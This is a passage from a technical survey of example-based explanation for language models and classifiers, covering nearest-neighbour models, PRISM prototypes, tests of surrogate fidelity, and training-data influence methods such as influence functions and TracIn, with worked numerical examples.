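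Even the retrieved part is hard to show in full. The main experiments used 1,024 neighbours per word, which *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) describes as a shortcut to avoid computing a distribution over the whole datastore. In a real example ending in "Bizet's", retrieval gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624, but the two "Carmen" passages that Khandelwal and colleagues print account for only 0.42 of it. Eight neighbours were enough to beat the best earlier systems, so a shorter list is possible with some loss of accuracy. The distances may also be approximate, because programs usually compress the stored vectors. Computing the weights from uncompressed vectors improved perplexity on development data from 16.5 to 16.06.

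### PRISM: splitting the output among prototypes

The nearest-neighbour model adds exemplars alongside an ordinary prediction but does not explain that prediction. In *PRISM*, Ley and Adebayo (2025) try to explain the ordinary prediction itself by splitting it among learned prototypes. They work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models. The developers released a fuller set of experiments in July 2026.

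*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "prototype" in a different sense, for learned vectors that replace the attention step of a language model and pass information between positions in the text. Some of these vectors come to represent a concept such as "woman", but they are not tied to particular training examples.

PRISM keeps the usual network up to the last representation r, which is the vector for the latest token. It then does the following:

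1. It computes the cosine between r and every prototype pᵢ, multiplies it by a learned constant, and replaces negative values with zero.
2. It keeps the k largest values as activations aᵢ and sets the others to zero.
3. It adds up the active prototypes, weighted by their activations, to get an approximation of r.
4. It computes the residual e, which is r minus this approximation.

The output layer W is linear, so the scores of all possible next tokens split into a sum:

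Wr = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + We

In this example, r = (2, 1), there are three prototypes, k = 2, and the learned constant is 1. The output weights are (1, 0.5) for "help" and (0.5, 1) for "love".

| Source | Activation | Added to "help" | Added to "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2, 0) | 0.89 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Prototype (0, 2) | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Prototype (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual | | 0.3 | 0.2 |
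| Total | | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The mixture is sparse because few prototypes are active, and non-negative because no activation is below zero. A prototype can still lower a token's score, since Wpᵢ can have negative entries.

The split is exact whatever the prototypes are, because the approximation and the residual always add up to r. If we shorten the first prototype to (1, 0), its contribution to "help" drops from 1.8 to 0.9, the residual's contribution rises by the same amount, and the score stays at 2.5. We could split any language model's scores this way using random vectors. PRISM's explanations are therefore informative only if training makes the residual small and puts the prototypes close to real training examples.

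### How training ties prototypes to text

PRISM's training loss combines the usual next-token prediction loss, the squared length of the residual, and two clustering terms. Like the extra terms in ProtoTEx's loss, the clustering terms pull each prototype towards at least one training example and each example towards at least one prototype. In PRISM, however, the examples are single tokens, and closeness is measured by cosine similarity.

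The developers tested the clustering objectives on a small model trained on simple children's stories, with 1,024 prototypes, 16 of them active at a time. The objectives raised the average cosine between a prototype and its closest token from 0.18 to 0.99 and increased the prediction loss by less than 1%. The prototypes also became more relevant to the text. For the word "cake" in "she made a big, yummy cake", the main contributor was a prototype that favoured "tiger" and "gorilla" without clustering, and one that favoured "cake" and "pastry" with it.

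The same result is hard to get from a model that has already been trained. When the developers added prototypes to an ordinary trained model and adjusted only its last parts, the average cosine was at most 0.47.

After training, a program runs training text through the model and keeps the tokens that activate each prototype most strongly. These tokens and the words before them form the prototype's neighbourhood. One prototype in the largest model has neighbours such as "aims to build a sense of" and favours "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" as the next word. Another has the neighbour "The Riverwalk in San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", in that order. The Riverwalk is in San Antonio, so this prototype can explain why the model names a city but not why it would choose "Antonio".

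Ley and Adebayo report that the neighbours stop improving much after the program has scanned about 1% of the training data. This means that the search takes little compute, but also that the texts shown are typical members of a group. The texts that moved the prototype during training may be among the 99% that the program did not scan. More than half of the prototypes in the largest model deal with word endings and grammar, so the explanations for many tokens are correct but uninteresting.

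### Accuracy against ordinary models

The developers trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary models of the same design. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on seven multiple-choice tests after training on 10 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or Nemotron-CC, two web collections.

| Size and training text | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM |
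|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, FineWeb-Edu | 44.2 | 42.9 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| 350M, FineWeb-Edu | 46.2 | 44.9 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| 760M, FineWeb-Edu | 47.4 | 45.2 | 16.2 | 18.4 |
| 1.6B, FineWeb-Edu | 48.9 | 49.0 | 15.2 | 16.0 |
| 1.6B, Nemotron-CC | 49.7 | 47.3 | 15.5 | 17.9 |

PRISM's accuracy is at most 2.4 points lower in these pairs, but models this small are close to guessing on some of the tests. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, both of the 1.6-billion-parameter FineWeb-Edu models score about 52%. Perplexity is a more sensitive measure, and PRISM's is 5% to 15% worse in every pair.

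PRISM's longest run used 50 billion tokens from Nemotron-CC and reached an accuracy of 49.8%. It needed five times as much text to match the accuracy that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion tokens. The developers did not train an ordinary model on 50 billion tokens, so we can't tell how large the gap would be if both models had trained on that much text. The extra computation is small. The prototypes add 1.7% to the parameters of the largest model, and training runs at 97% of the normal speed.

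### Adjusting and suppressing prototypes

If the predictions depend on the prototypes, changing the prototypes' contributions should change the output in a sensible way. In one experiment, the developers froze a PRISM model with 1.6 billion parameters and used each test's training questions to learn a correction that raises or lowers each answer's score according to which prototypes are active. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 40.6% to 43.3%. Most of the gain came from one test of easy science questions, where accuracy rose by 6.4 points, compared with 1.1 to 2.0 points on the others. The average excludes questions with two options, on which the correction gave no consistent gain.

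The same procedure gained only 0.3 points with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a trained model's representations into parts. The autoencoder learned from 10 million tokens and the prototypes from 10 billion, so the comparison favours the prototypes. Comparing the prototypes with a correction learned directly from the representation r would have shown whether they help at all.

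One of the corrected questions asks what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb. The frozen model chose "white light". The correction weakened a prototype for colour words and strengthened two for electricity and heat, and the answer changed to "heat". The neighbourhoods of the strengthened prototypes include a passage on how these bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. Finding this passage is helpful to an auditor, but it doesn't show that the model learned the fact there, since it would have learned the same thing from many other pages.

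In the suppression experiment, the developers found 86 prototypes, out of 16,384, that favour sexual words. While the model generated text, they subtracted five times these prototypes' contributions from the scores. Another language model rated 50,000 pairs of outputs for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2. The average fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and the rating for writing quality stayed at about 1.0 out of 2. Among the 555 outputs with the highest rating, the average fell from 2 to 0.14.

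This simple change has a large effect. But the developers chose these prototypes because they raise the scores of sexual words, so subtracting them must lower those scores. A direct penalty on the same words might have worked equally well, but the experiment didn't include one. The suppression also acts on flagged prototypes outside the active set, which the explanation doesn't list. The replacement text is often off topic. For example, a prompt about explicit content led to a passage about camera settings.

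### Does a neighbourhood cause the prediction?

Ley and Adebayo claim that PRISM can trace each output to training data with no more computation than it takes to generate a token. They divide each active prototype's activation among the training tokens in its neighbourhood, usually equally. If the activation is 0.6 and the neighbourhood has 100 tokens, an equal split gives each token 0.006. A training token gets the same credit from that prototype whenever it is active at that strength, whichever word the model generates.

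The calculation also ignores how much each prototype contributed to the chosen word. In the example with "help" and "love", the first two prototypes each add 0.9 to "love", but the first prototype's activation is twice as high, so its neighbourhood gets twice as much credit. Koulogeorge and colleagues criticised prototype classifiers for the same mistake. An auditor can avoid this by ranking prototypes by their contribution to the score, which PRISM makes available.

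The developers also tested the small stories model by removing whole parts of its output. Removing the prototypes' contribution raised the prediction loss by 8.1, while removing the residual raised it by 0.6. They conclude that the model's predictions depend mostly on the prototypes. But a version without the clustering objectives gave almost the same figures, 7.9 and 0.6, even though its prototypes were far from any training text. The test therefore shows that the approximation of r is good but gives no information about the neighbourhoods.

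More relevant evidence comes from estimating the influence of training texts. The developers calculate how each text would move the prototypes and how that movement would change a prediction. On the stories model, the resulting rankings overlapped substantially with those from an established method that covers the whole network, and the fastest version of the calculation took about 1/470 of the time. The comparison used only five contexts, and the established method is also an approximation.

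The estimate also depends on holding the residual fixed. Recomputing the residual after moving a prototype would keep their sum equal to r, so no prediction would change. A training text affects later predictions by changing W and the network that produces r. The calculation omits this effect. The direct test would be to delete a neighbourhood from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. The developers have not done this but name retraining as an important next step.

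### The layers below and larger models

The prototypes sit only at the output. In the largest model, 48 layers turn the text into r before any prototype becomes active. PRISM can show that a prototype for heat raised the score of "heat", but not how those layers linked the question to wasted energy. Any reasoning in those layers is as hidden as in an ordinary model. The developers suggest putting prototypes in the earlier layers too, but have not built such a model.

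They have also not tested whether explanations of single tokens can be combined to explain a sentence or a document. Summing the credit each training text receives for every token in an answer would rank the texts, but common phrases and grammar could dominate the ranking.

The evidence on training influence comes from the smallest PRISM model, which the developers trained on children's stories, and no PRISM model has more than 1.6 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a model about five times as large, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and reports that the model can trace its output to training data. But its design differs from PRISM's. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* describes its central module as built around more than 33,000 concepts, which the company had used to annotate the training text in advance. Its results therefore can't show whether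 PRISM's prototypes would stay close to coherent groups of training examples in a model of that size.

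## Checking that the explanation reproduces the model's predictions

PRISM's prototypes are part of the model whose outputs they explain. A surrogate, such as Schmaltz's weighted vote of eight exemplars, is a second model, and its exemplars can explain the first model's predictions only if both models make the same predictions. An auditor can check this by running both on texts not used to fit the surrogate.

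### A testing procedure

The test texts need human labels. Measuring agreement doesn't require them, but finding the model's errors does.

1. Fix the surrogate's representation, distance, support set, K and fitted parameters, then run it and the model on the test texts.
2. Compute output agreement and compare it with the agreement expected by chance.
3. Compute agreement on the texts that the model gets wrong.
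4. Compare the two models' scores, separately for each true class.
5. Sort the texts by the model's probability for its predicted class, and see where the disagreements fall.
6. Repeat the tests on texts from a different source.
7. Repeat them with a cruder surrogate that stores only one average vector per class.

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses the name "surrogate fidelity" for output agreement, the share of inputs that both models assign to the same class.

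### Why high overall agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 texts into two classes and makes 40 errors. Its surrogate makes 50 errors, r of them on texts the model also gets wrong. With two classes, each text has only one wrong answer, so the two models agree whenever both are wrong. Both are right on 1,000 − 40 − 50 + r texts and both are wrong on r, so they agree on 910 + 2r texts.

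| Shared errors (r) | Texts on which they agree | Agreement on the model's 40 errors | Agreement on its 960 correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 914 | 5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 950 | 50% | 96.9% |
| 36 | 982 | 90% | 98.5% |

The first row shows what we would expect if the errors were unrelated, since 5% of the model's 40 errors is 2. Two classifiers this accurate would therefore agree on 91.4% of the texts even if they had nothing else in common. The most closely matched pair in the table agrees on 98.2% of the texts, only 6.8 percentage points more, but it agrees on 90% of the model's errors instead of 5%.

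*Beyond accuracy* (2020) makes the same argument about comparing image classifiers with people. When both are highly accurate, the cases on which they agree reveal little about whether they work in the same way, and their few errors are the most informative. A common correction for chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here the expected agreement is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914. Kappa is 0 for the first row, 0.42 for the second and 0.79 for the third.

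Forty errors are too few to measure agreement precisely. If the surrogate matches 36 of them, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Some of the errors may also come from wrong human labels, and any good classifier would share those errors. To allow for this, an auditor could train a second copy of the model from a different random start and measure how many errors it shares with the first.

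### Closeness of scores

Output agreement ignores confidence. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.51, they count as agreeing. If the model gives it 0.51 and the surrogate gives it 0.49, they count as disagreeing, although the probabilities are almost the same.

One way to compare confidence is to correlate the two models' log-odds. With two classes, the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one class's probability to the other's. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in one model's log-odds that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

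Pooling the classes can also make this figure misleading. Suppose half the texts are positive. The model's and the surrogate's log-odds both average 2 on positive texts and −2 on negative ones, and within each class they vary independently of each other with a variance of 1. The pooled variance is then 1 + 4 = 5 and the covariance is 4, so r² is (4/5)² = 0.64, even though it is zero within each class. The surrogate separates the classes but doesn't predict which positive texts the model scores higher than others.

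Real models show part of this effect. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when one language model can stand in for another. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the log-odds of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and GPT-4o had a pooled r² of 0.66. Among questions with the same true answer, r² was only 0.42 or 0.35, depending on the answer. They did not study exemplars, but the same calculation works for any surrogate.

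Schmaltz's vote cannot match the size of the network's scores, because it squeezes the stored scores into the range from −1 to 1 before averaging them. In one of his tests, the top-scoring quarter of the words the network flagged all scored above 16.5, which corresponds to a probability of almost exactly 1. For the vote, the cutoff for the top quarter was 0.91, or a probability of about 0.71. Schmaltz wanted to reproduce only the sign of the score, so it would be fairer to check whether the vote ranks words in the same order as the network.

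### Schmaltz's criterion

By Schmaltz's criterion, a faithful surrogate should predict the same class as the model, and any disagreements should be concentrated where the model's probability for its own prediction is low. A disagreement matters less if the model was close to predicting the other class.

With 36 shared errors, the surrogate and the model disagree on 18 of the 1,000 texts in the example. Suppose the model is unsure about 100 of the texts, and 15 of the disagreements are among them. The disagreement rate is then 15% on those 100 texts and 0.3% on the rest, so the surrogate meets the criterion well. If the disagreements were spread evenly, only about two would be among the 100.

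On exam sentences, Schmaltz found that the vote and the network agreed more often when the vote's output was far from zero. This held for both classes and all three of his networks. He sorted the words by the vote's output, not by the network's probability, so the result supports the second part of the criterion only indirectly. In *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations*, Schmaltz and Rasooly (2022) also report that their surrogates tend to diverge from the model where the model is unreliable.

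Schmaltz also observes that the two are more likely to disagree when one or both are wrong. This is weak evidence of faithfulness in a two-class task, because whenever two classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Even the unrelated classifiers in the table's first row agree on 95% of the model's correct predictions and 5% of its errors. Checking whether disagreements are concentrated among low-probability predictions is a better test, but an unrelated classifier may also be less accurate on the same texts, so an auditor should compare the surrogate with a cruder one here too.

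The pattern also matters in practice because an auditor is most likely to want an explanation when the model makes a mistake, which is when the surrogate is least likely to match the model.

### Agreement on exam sentences

Schmaltz measured agreement on 14,867 words from 972 exam sentences, using his networks for detecting grammatical errors. The table shows output agreement for one exemplar and for eight weighted by distance. The last column gives the F₀.₅ of the eight-exemplar vote, with the network's flags as the correct answers.

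| Network | Agreement, one exemplar (%) | Agreement, eight exemplars (%) | F₀.₅ on the network's flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sentence labels | 92.8 | 94.3 | 76.4 |
| Same, with min-max loss | 95.8 | 96.5 | 76.9 |
| Trained on word labels | 96.5 | 97.0 | 75.9 |

The agreement looks high partly because the networks flag few words. Judging by their precision and recall on the exam test set, they flag about 12%, 8% and 6% of words, in the order of the table. A surrogate that never flagged a word would agree with them on about 88%, 92% and 94% of words. If the networks flag words at similar rates in the development sentences, the eight exemplars remove only slightly more than half of the disagreements that such a surrogate would have.

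The F₀.₅ scores are more informative because they ignore words that neither the network nor the vote flags. They are almost the same for all three networks, even though output agreement differs by nearly three points. Precision and recall on the test set imply that the min-max network flagged about 3,340 words and its vote about 2,580, so the vote reproduced at most 77% of the network's flags.

These figures may be slightly optimistic, since Schmaltz used the same half of the development set to decide when to stop fitting the vote. The effect is probably small because the vote has only three fitted parameters.

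He did not report agreement on the network's errors, which would be the most useful figure. For words that express sentiment in film reviews, he compared the vote only with the true labels, so we don't know how often the vote flagged the same words as the network.

### Agreement on shifted data

A surrogate can match a model on familiar text but diverge from it on other kinds of text. The nearest exemplars to such text are farther away, and the surrogate's parameters were not fitted to it.

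Schmaltz's test set of exam and news sentences has 92,597 words. The min-max network flagged 7,327 of them, and the vote flagged 5,837 when its support set contained only exam sentences. The two disagreed on at least 1,490 words, the difference between these counts, and at most 13,164, their sum. Agreement was therefore between 86% and 98%, a range too wide to tell whether it fell when the text changed.

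The news sentences also show a limit of the criterion. The network was almost certain of every flag in its highest-scoring quarter, but only 43% of those flags were real errors. Many of its mistakes were therefore outside the low-probability region, where the criterion tolerates disagreement. A faithful surrogate should reproduce these confident mistakes, and a test of faithfulness should count them separately.

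Editing the support set makes the vote diverge much further from the network. With the 50,000 news sentences in the support set, the vote found errors more accurately. But its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 2,100 words, so it reproduced at most 29% of the network's flags. For the rest, its exemplars support the opposite prediction.

### One average vector per class

High agreement might come from the general layout of the representation space rather than from the individual neighbours. To test this, an auditor can group the stored vectors by the class the model predicts for them and average each group. A control surrogate then assigns each new text to the class with the nearest average. It uses the same space and distance as the exemplar surrogate but retrieves no individual neighbours.

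With two averages and Euclidean distance, the control's boundary is flat and lies halfway between the averages. A linear final layer also draws a flat boundary between two classes, so the control may reproduce a classifier's predictions well when training has gathered each class into one compact group. In the wrapper experiments by Su and colleagues, predicting from one cluster centre per class reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests this control can be hard to outperform.

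Suppose the exemplar vote agrees with the model on 982 of the 1,000 texts, including 36 of the 40 that the model gets wrong. If the averages agree with the model on 980 texts, including 35 of those errors, the individual neighbours add little. The eight reviews shown with a prediction then illustrate a class, and eight others from the same class might have worked just as well.

If the averages match only 10 of the 40 errors, the neighbours matter more. The model might label most sarcastic reviews "positive". A sarcastic review could lie close to stored sarcastic reviews that the model also labelled "positive", so the vote would reproduce the mistake. The average of all the reviews the model labels "positive" would mostly reflect sincere praise, so it could fail to reproduce the mistake.

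Schmaltz did not run this control, but his one-exemplar results partly substitute for it. A single neighbour gives most of the agreement, and the other seven add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points.

### The same predictions for different reasons

A surrogate could reproduce every one of the model's predictions and still work differently. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven language models in pairs by removing one sentence at a time from the input and recording how each model's log-odds changed. The median r² was 0.72 for the log-odds but only 0.45 for the changes, and it was lower for the changes in every pair. Part of this gap comes from pooling questions whose true answers differ, since the gap narrowed among questions with the same true answer and reversed where both models answered correctly. Still, the r² of 0.45 means that the models often differed in which sentences affected their predictions.

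An auditor could do the same with an exemplar surrogate. If deleting a sentence lowers the model's score sharply but barely changes the surrogate's, the two depend on different parts of the text, even if they predict the same class.

Surrogates that use different sets of exemplars can also be similarly accurate. Schmaltz and Rasooly first built a vote of 25 training examples, then approximated that vote with a weighted average over a separate set of labelled texts. The two surrogates stored different examples, but their scores were within one percentage point of each other on all five test sets. We therefore can't tell from similar scores which set of examples gives the better explanation.

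The 2021 surrogate can also match the network's predictions more easily because its formula includes the network's own scores for the stored tokens. High agreement can therefore show that the network treats nearby tokens alike, but not why it gave those tokens their scores. To measure how much the surrogate depends on the stored scores, one could refit the vote with only the human labels and see how far agreement falls.

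A surrogate can also agree with the model it explains when its vectors come from a separate model, as ProtoSurE's results with different encoders showed. The surrogate therefore needs the model randomisation test described earlier as well as a test of agreement.

The difference between a model's predictions and its reasons matters most when someone wants to hide the reasons. Lyu and colleagues cite studies of recidivism, college admissions and credit in which a model relied on features such as race or gender, and an unfaithful explanation could hide this. They also warn that researchers usually choose a single test of faithfulness, sometimes one that rests on doubtful assumptions, so results from different papers often can't be compared.

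### Using the surrogate in place of the model

If the surrogate is as accurate as the model, an organisation can use the surrogate to make its predictions, as with a wrapper box, and whether the two agree then doesn't matter. Schmaltz and Rasooly do this, and justify it by comparing their surrogate's performance with the network's. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for grammar, where it gives F₀.₅ on a scale from 0 to 100.

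| Test set | Network | Vote of 25 exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, first set | 77 | 77 |
| Protein structure, second set | 70 | 71 |
| Grammar, with added news sentences | 40 | 43 |
| Film reviews | 93 | 93 |
| Twitter messages, after training on film reviews | 78 | 79 |

This is good evidence that the substitution reduces accuracy only a little on these tasks, including the two with shifted data, but it is poor evidence that the vote explains the network. The Twitter figures, for example, are consistent with the vote and the network agreeing on anywhere from 57% to 99% of examples.

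The substitution can also change the kinds of errors a system makes. On Schmaltz's exam sentences, replacing the min-max network with its vote raised precision from 54.9% to 62.1% but lowered recall from 29.1% to 25.4%. A teacher who wants to catch as many mistakes as possible might prefer the network, even though the vote has the higher F₀.₅. An organisation should therefore compare errors by class, and by the groups of people they affect, before switching.

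High agreement alone can't justify the substitution either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers and found that surrogates could match a network's predictions closely but lose its accuracy advantage over simpler models. Several surrogates did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The same can happen when a network predicts classes. If a network is 95% accurate and its surrogate agrees with it on 97% of inputs, the surrogate may be only 92% accurate, because all the disagreements could be on inputs the network gets right. A simple classifier with 93% accuracy would then be a better replacement.

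If the surrogate passes these tests, the defence works for future predictions, although the original network still has to compute the representations and the stored scores. The defence doesn't work for decisions the network has already made. A person who wants to contest such a decision needs an explanation of the network's prediction, so the surrogate must at least agree with the network on that case.

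## Testing whether the retrieved examples influenced the model

A surrogate can reproduce every prediction without showing that its exemplars affected the original model. The model may represent a new review and a training review similarly even if leaving out the training review would have made no difference, because many other reviews contained the same information.

Take a very simple classifier that estimates the chance that a review with the word "superb" is positive as

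(positive training reviews with the word + 1) / (all training reviews with the word + 2)

If 100 training reviews contain the word and all are positive, the estimate is 101/102, or 0.990. Removing one of them gives 100/101, which is still 0.990 after rounding, but removing all 100 lowers the estimate to 0.5. Any of these reviews would make a sensible exemplar, even though removing it alone would barely change the estimate. If only one training review had contained the word, the estimate would be 0.67, and removing that review would lower it to 0.5.

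*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires only that the model represent the retrieved examples similarly to its output. It does not claim that those examples influenced the model during training.

### Influence as the effect of removal

The usual definition compares two training runs:

influence of z = loss on the test text after training without z − loss after training on everything

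The loss is −log of the probability of the label being explained, so a positive influence means that training on example z made that label more probable. In the "superb" example, a review has an influence of about 0.0001 if it is one of 100 containing the word, and about 0.29 if it is the only one.

Measuring the influence of 10,000 training examples by retraining without each one takes 10,000 extra training runs. Two runs on identical data can also give different predictions, because training usually starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order. Researchers have therefore looked for estimates that require less computation.

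### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics. They calculate how the finished model would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight in the training loss, then extrapolate to removing the example:

influence of z ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

Here n is the number of training examples, and g_test and g_z are the gradients of the two losses. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, moving the parameters that way barely raises the average loss on the other examples, so z has more effect there.

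Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang's score is negative for a helpful example, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a user should check the convention before reading a list of "top" examples.

A training example's estimated influence can differ sharply from its similarity to the test example. In a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made the model less confident that a test image was a 7. A dot product between the images can't show this because pixel values are never negative, so every dot product counts as similarity.

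The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a loss shaped like a single bowl, which can hold for logistic regression but doesn't for deep networks. For logistic regression, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. The Hessian is also enormous, with about 10¹⁷ entries for a BERT with 340 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building it, but the computation needed to explain each prediction still grows with the number of training examples times the number of parameters.

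### TracIn: adding up gradient products during training

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measure how much the loss on a test text fell whenever training used a particular example. If training takes one example at a time, these changes add up to the total fall in loss from start to finish. Tracing every step is impractical, so they use a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

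TracIn(z, test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ (g_z · g_test at checkpoint i)

The step size ηᵢ sets how far training moved the parameters along the gradient. A positive product means a step on z lowers the test loss. The formula assumes small steps of ordinary gradient descent and one visit to each example between checkpoints. It requires the saved checkpoints and a gradient for every training example at each one, but not a Hessian or an exact minimum.

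For a linear final layer, the product at one checkpoint is (e·e′)(r·r′), where r is the representation and e is the predicted probabilities minus the correct label. The table applies this to the review "This movie is great. I love it." and the three stored reviews from the start, with a step size of 1. One column covers only the weights W, and the other also includes the constants b, assuming training can change them too.

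| Stored review | Distance | Product × 1,000, W only | Product × 1,000, W and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is awesome (positive) | 0.24 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| The TV show is great (positive) | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| I wanted to love this movie (negative) | 3.00 | 3.8 | −2.5 |

With W only, the farthest review has twice the score of the nearest. The model is already almost certain about the two positive reviews, so another training step on them would change little. It is less sure about the negative review, and learning that label also pushes its prediction for the new review towards "positive". When b is included, the negative review goes from most helpful to harmful. The choice of parameters can therefore change whether a training example appears to help or harm a prediction.

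The choice of checkpoints also affects the result. Earlier in training, the model's predictions for the positive reviews would have been less certain, so those reviews would have received more credit. On handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did. But according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation.

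TracIn also treats copies differently from removing examples and retraining. If the training data contains 100 identical "superb" reviews, TracIn can give each one a share of the credit, although removing any one of them would change nothing. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the model did learn from the copies together. But it means an example can have a high TracIn score even if the prediction would be the same without it.

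TracIn was tested mainly on finding wrong labels. The researchers changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. This supports using TracIn to find labelling errors, but gives no direct evidence about which images caused a given prediction.

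The researchers also applied TracIn to encyclopedia entries. For an entry on the Spanish president Manuel Azaña, the training examples that most opposed the label "office holder" included a poet and a pop singer who had also been politicians but were labelled "artist". To get a readable list, they first removed training examples that the model had misclassified, because these had large gradients that put them near the top for many unrelated entries.

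### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split a class score into contributions from all the training examples:

score = Σᵢ αᵢ (rᵢ · r_test), where αᵢ = −eᵢ / (2λn)

Here eᵢ is example i's error for that class, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large final-layer weights. The result resembles an exemplar vote that uses a dot product to measure similarity. If the model already predicts an example's label with near certainty, the example's error is close to zero, so it has hardly any vote.

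The split is exact if training used this penalty and the final layer has reached a point where the gradient of the whole loss is zero. Even then, it doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example, because retraining without that example would change the other examples' errors, and so their votes.

If a model was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit its final layer to imitate the model's original outputs. On a CIFAR-10 network this took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the originals. The errors in the formula then measure how far the new layer's outputs are from the original ones, not how far the model's outputs are from the human labels. Garima and colleagues object that the refitted model may not be faithful to the original, and that the method ignores any influence training examples have through the lower layers.

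### Removing the nearest neighbours and retraining

*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) tested removal directly on two image models, one for MNIST's handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. The results may not carry over to language models.

They first checked how often the network's prediction for 1,000 test images matched the label of the nearest training image by cosine similarity. Agreement rose from 96.2% in the first layer to 99.8% in the last on the digits, and from 32.8% to 88.1% on the photographs, so they chose neighbours in the last layer.

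For each of 500 test images, they then removed the image's nearest neighbours from the training set, retrained the model from scratch, and compared the predictions.

| Neighbours removed | Digits: predictions changed (%) | Photographs: predictions changed (%) | Photographs: average change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 21.2 | −0.41 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 23.2 | −0.45 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 22.8 | −0.34 |
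| 15 | 0.6 | 23.4 | −0.08 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 19.5 | −0.53 |

One photograph in 50,000 is unlikely to decide a fifth of the predictions, especially when removing 20 has no more effect than removing one. The average loss on the photographs even fell when the model was trained without the neighbours. Random differences between training runs probably explain most of the changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report retraining on the full data as a control, so their figures can't separate the effect of removal from this noise.

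Removing the training images ranked highest by influence functions changed 19% to 23% of predictions on the photographs, about as many as removing neighbours did. The comparison was uneven, though, because the influence-function experiment searched only 1,000 training examples, tested 100 images, and froze every layer except the last.

A better experiment would retrain the model perhaps 20 times on all the data, 20 times without the neighbours, and 20 times without an equal number of random examples from the same class. If a prediction changes in four of the full-data runs and five of the runs without the neighbours, the experiment gives no evidence that the neighbours mattered. The subset search in wrapper boxes avoids the noise from retraining by keeping the vectors fixed.

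### Do different methods find the same examples?

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods for language models and also looked at the five documents that each method ranks as most similar to a given document. They compared the lists from four methods by hand: raw gradients, the model's last-token representation, a separate text-embedding model, and BM25, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight. For each pair of methods, they picked the document whose two lists overlapped most, and the table shows how many of the five entries matched.

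| Pair of methods | Fact-tracing data | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and keyword search | 1 | 2 |
| Gradients and text-embedding model | 4 | 2 |
| Gradients and model's representation | 3 | 2 |
| Keyword search and text-embedding model | 3 | 2 |
| Keyword search and model's representation | 5 | 4 |
| Text-embedding model and model's representation | 4 | 2 |

On maths problems, five of the six pairs never shared more than two documents. Keyword search often matched repeated prompt templates, while gradients and embeddings tended to match the structure of the answer. Schoenegger and Roth advise choosing two methods of the same type when a method that takes little compute shortlists documents for one that takes more. A shortlist based on representations could leave out the documents that a gradient method would rank highest.

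The study did not remove any documents or retrain the models, so it doesn't show whether the different lists have the same effect on a model. Even a perfect match between the lists wouldn't show that the documents had influenced the model.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, deleted the top-ranked documents from a fact-tracing dataset, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. With the largest deletion, accuracy fell by 30% for EK-FAC, which approximates influence functions, but by only 8% for TRAK, another gradient method with a curvature correction, and 7% for plain gradient products. Methods of the same type can therefore select documents with very different effects.

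### Tracing invented facts

Yu and colleagues also ran a test where they knew the source of each fact. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on documents about invented functions, such as one that always returns the same value. Only these documents could have taught the model the answers. For each question, they counted how many of the N documents about the right function appeared among a method's top N results.

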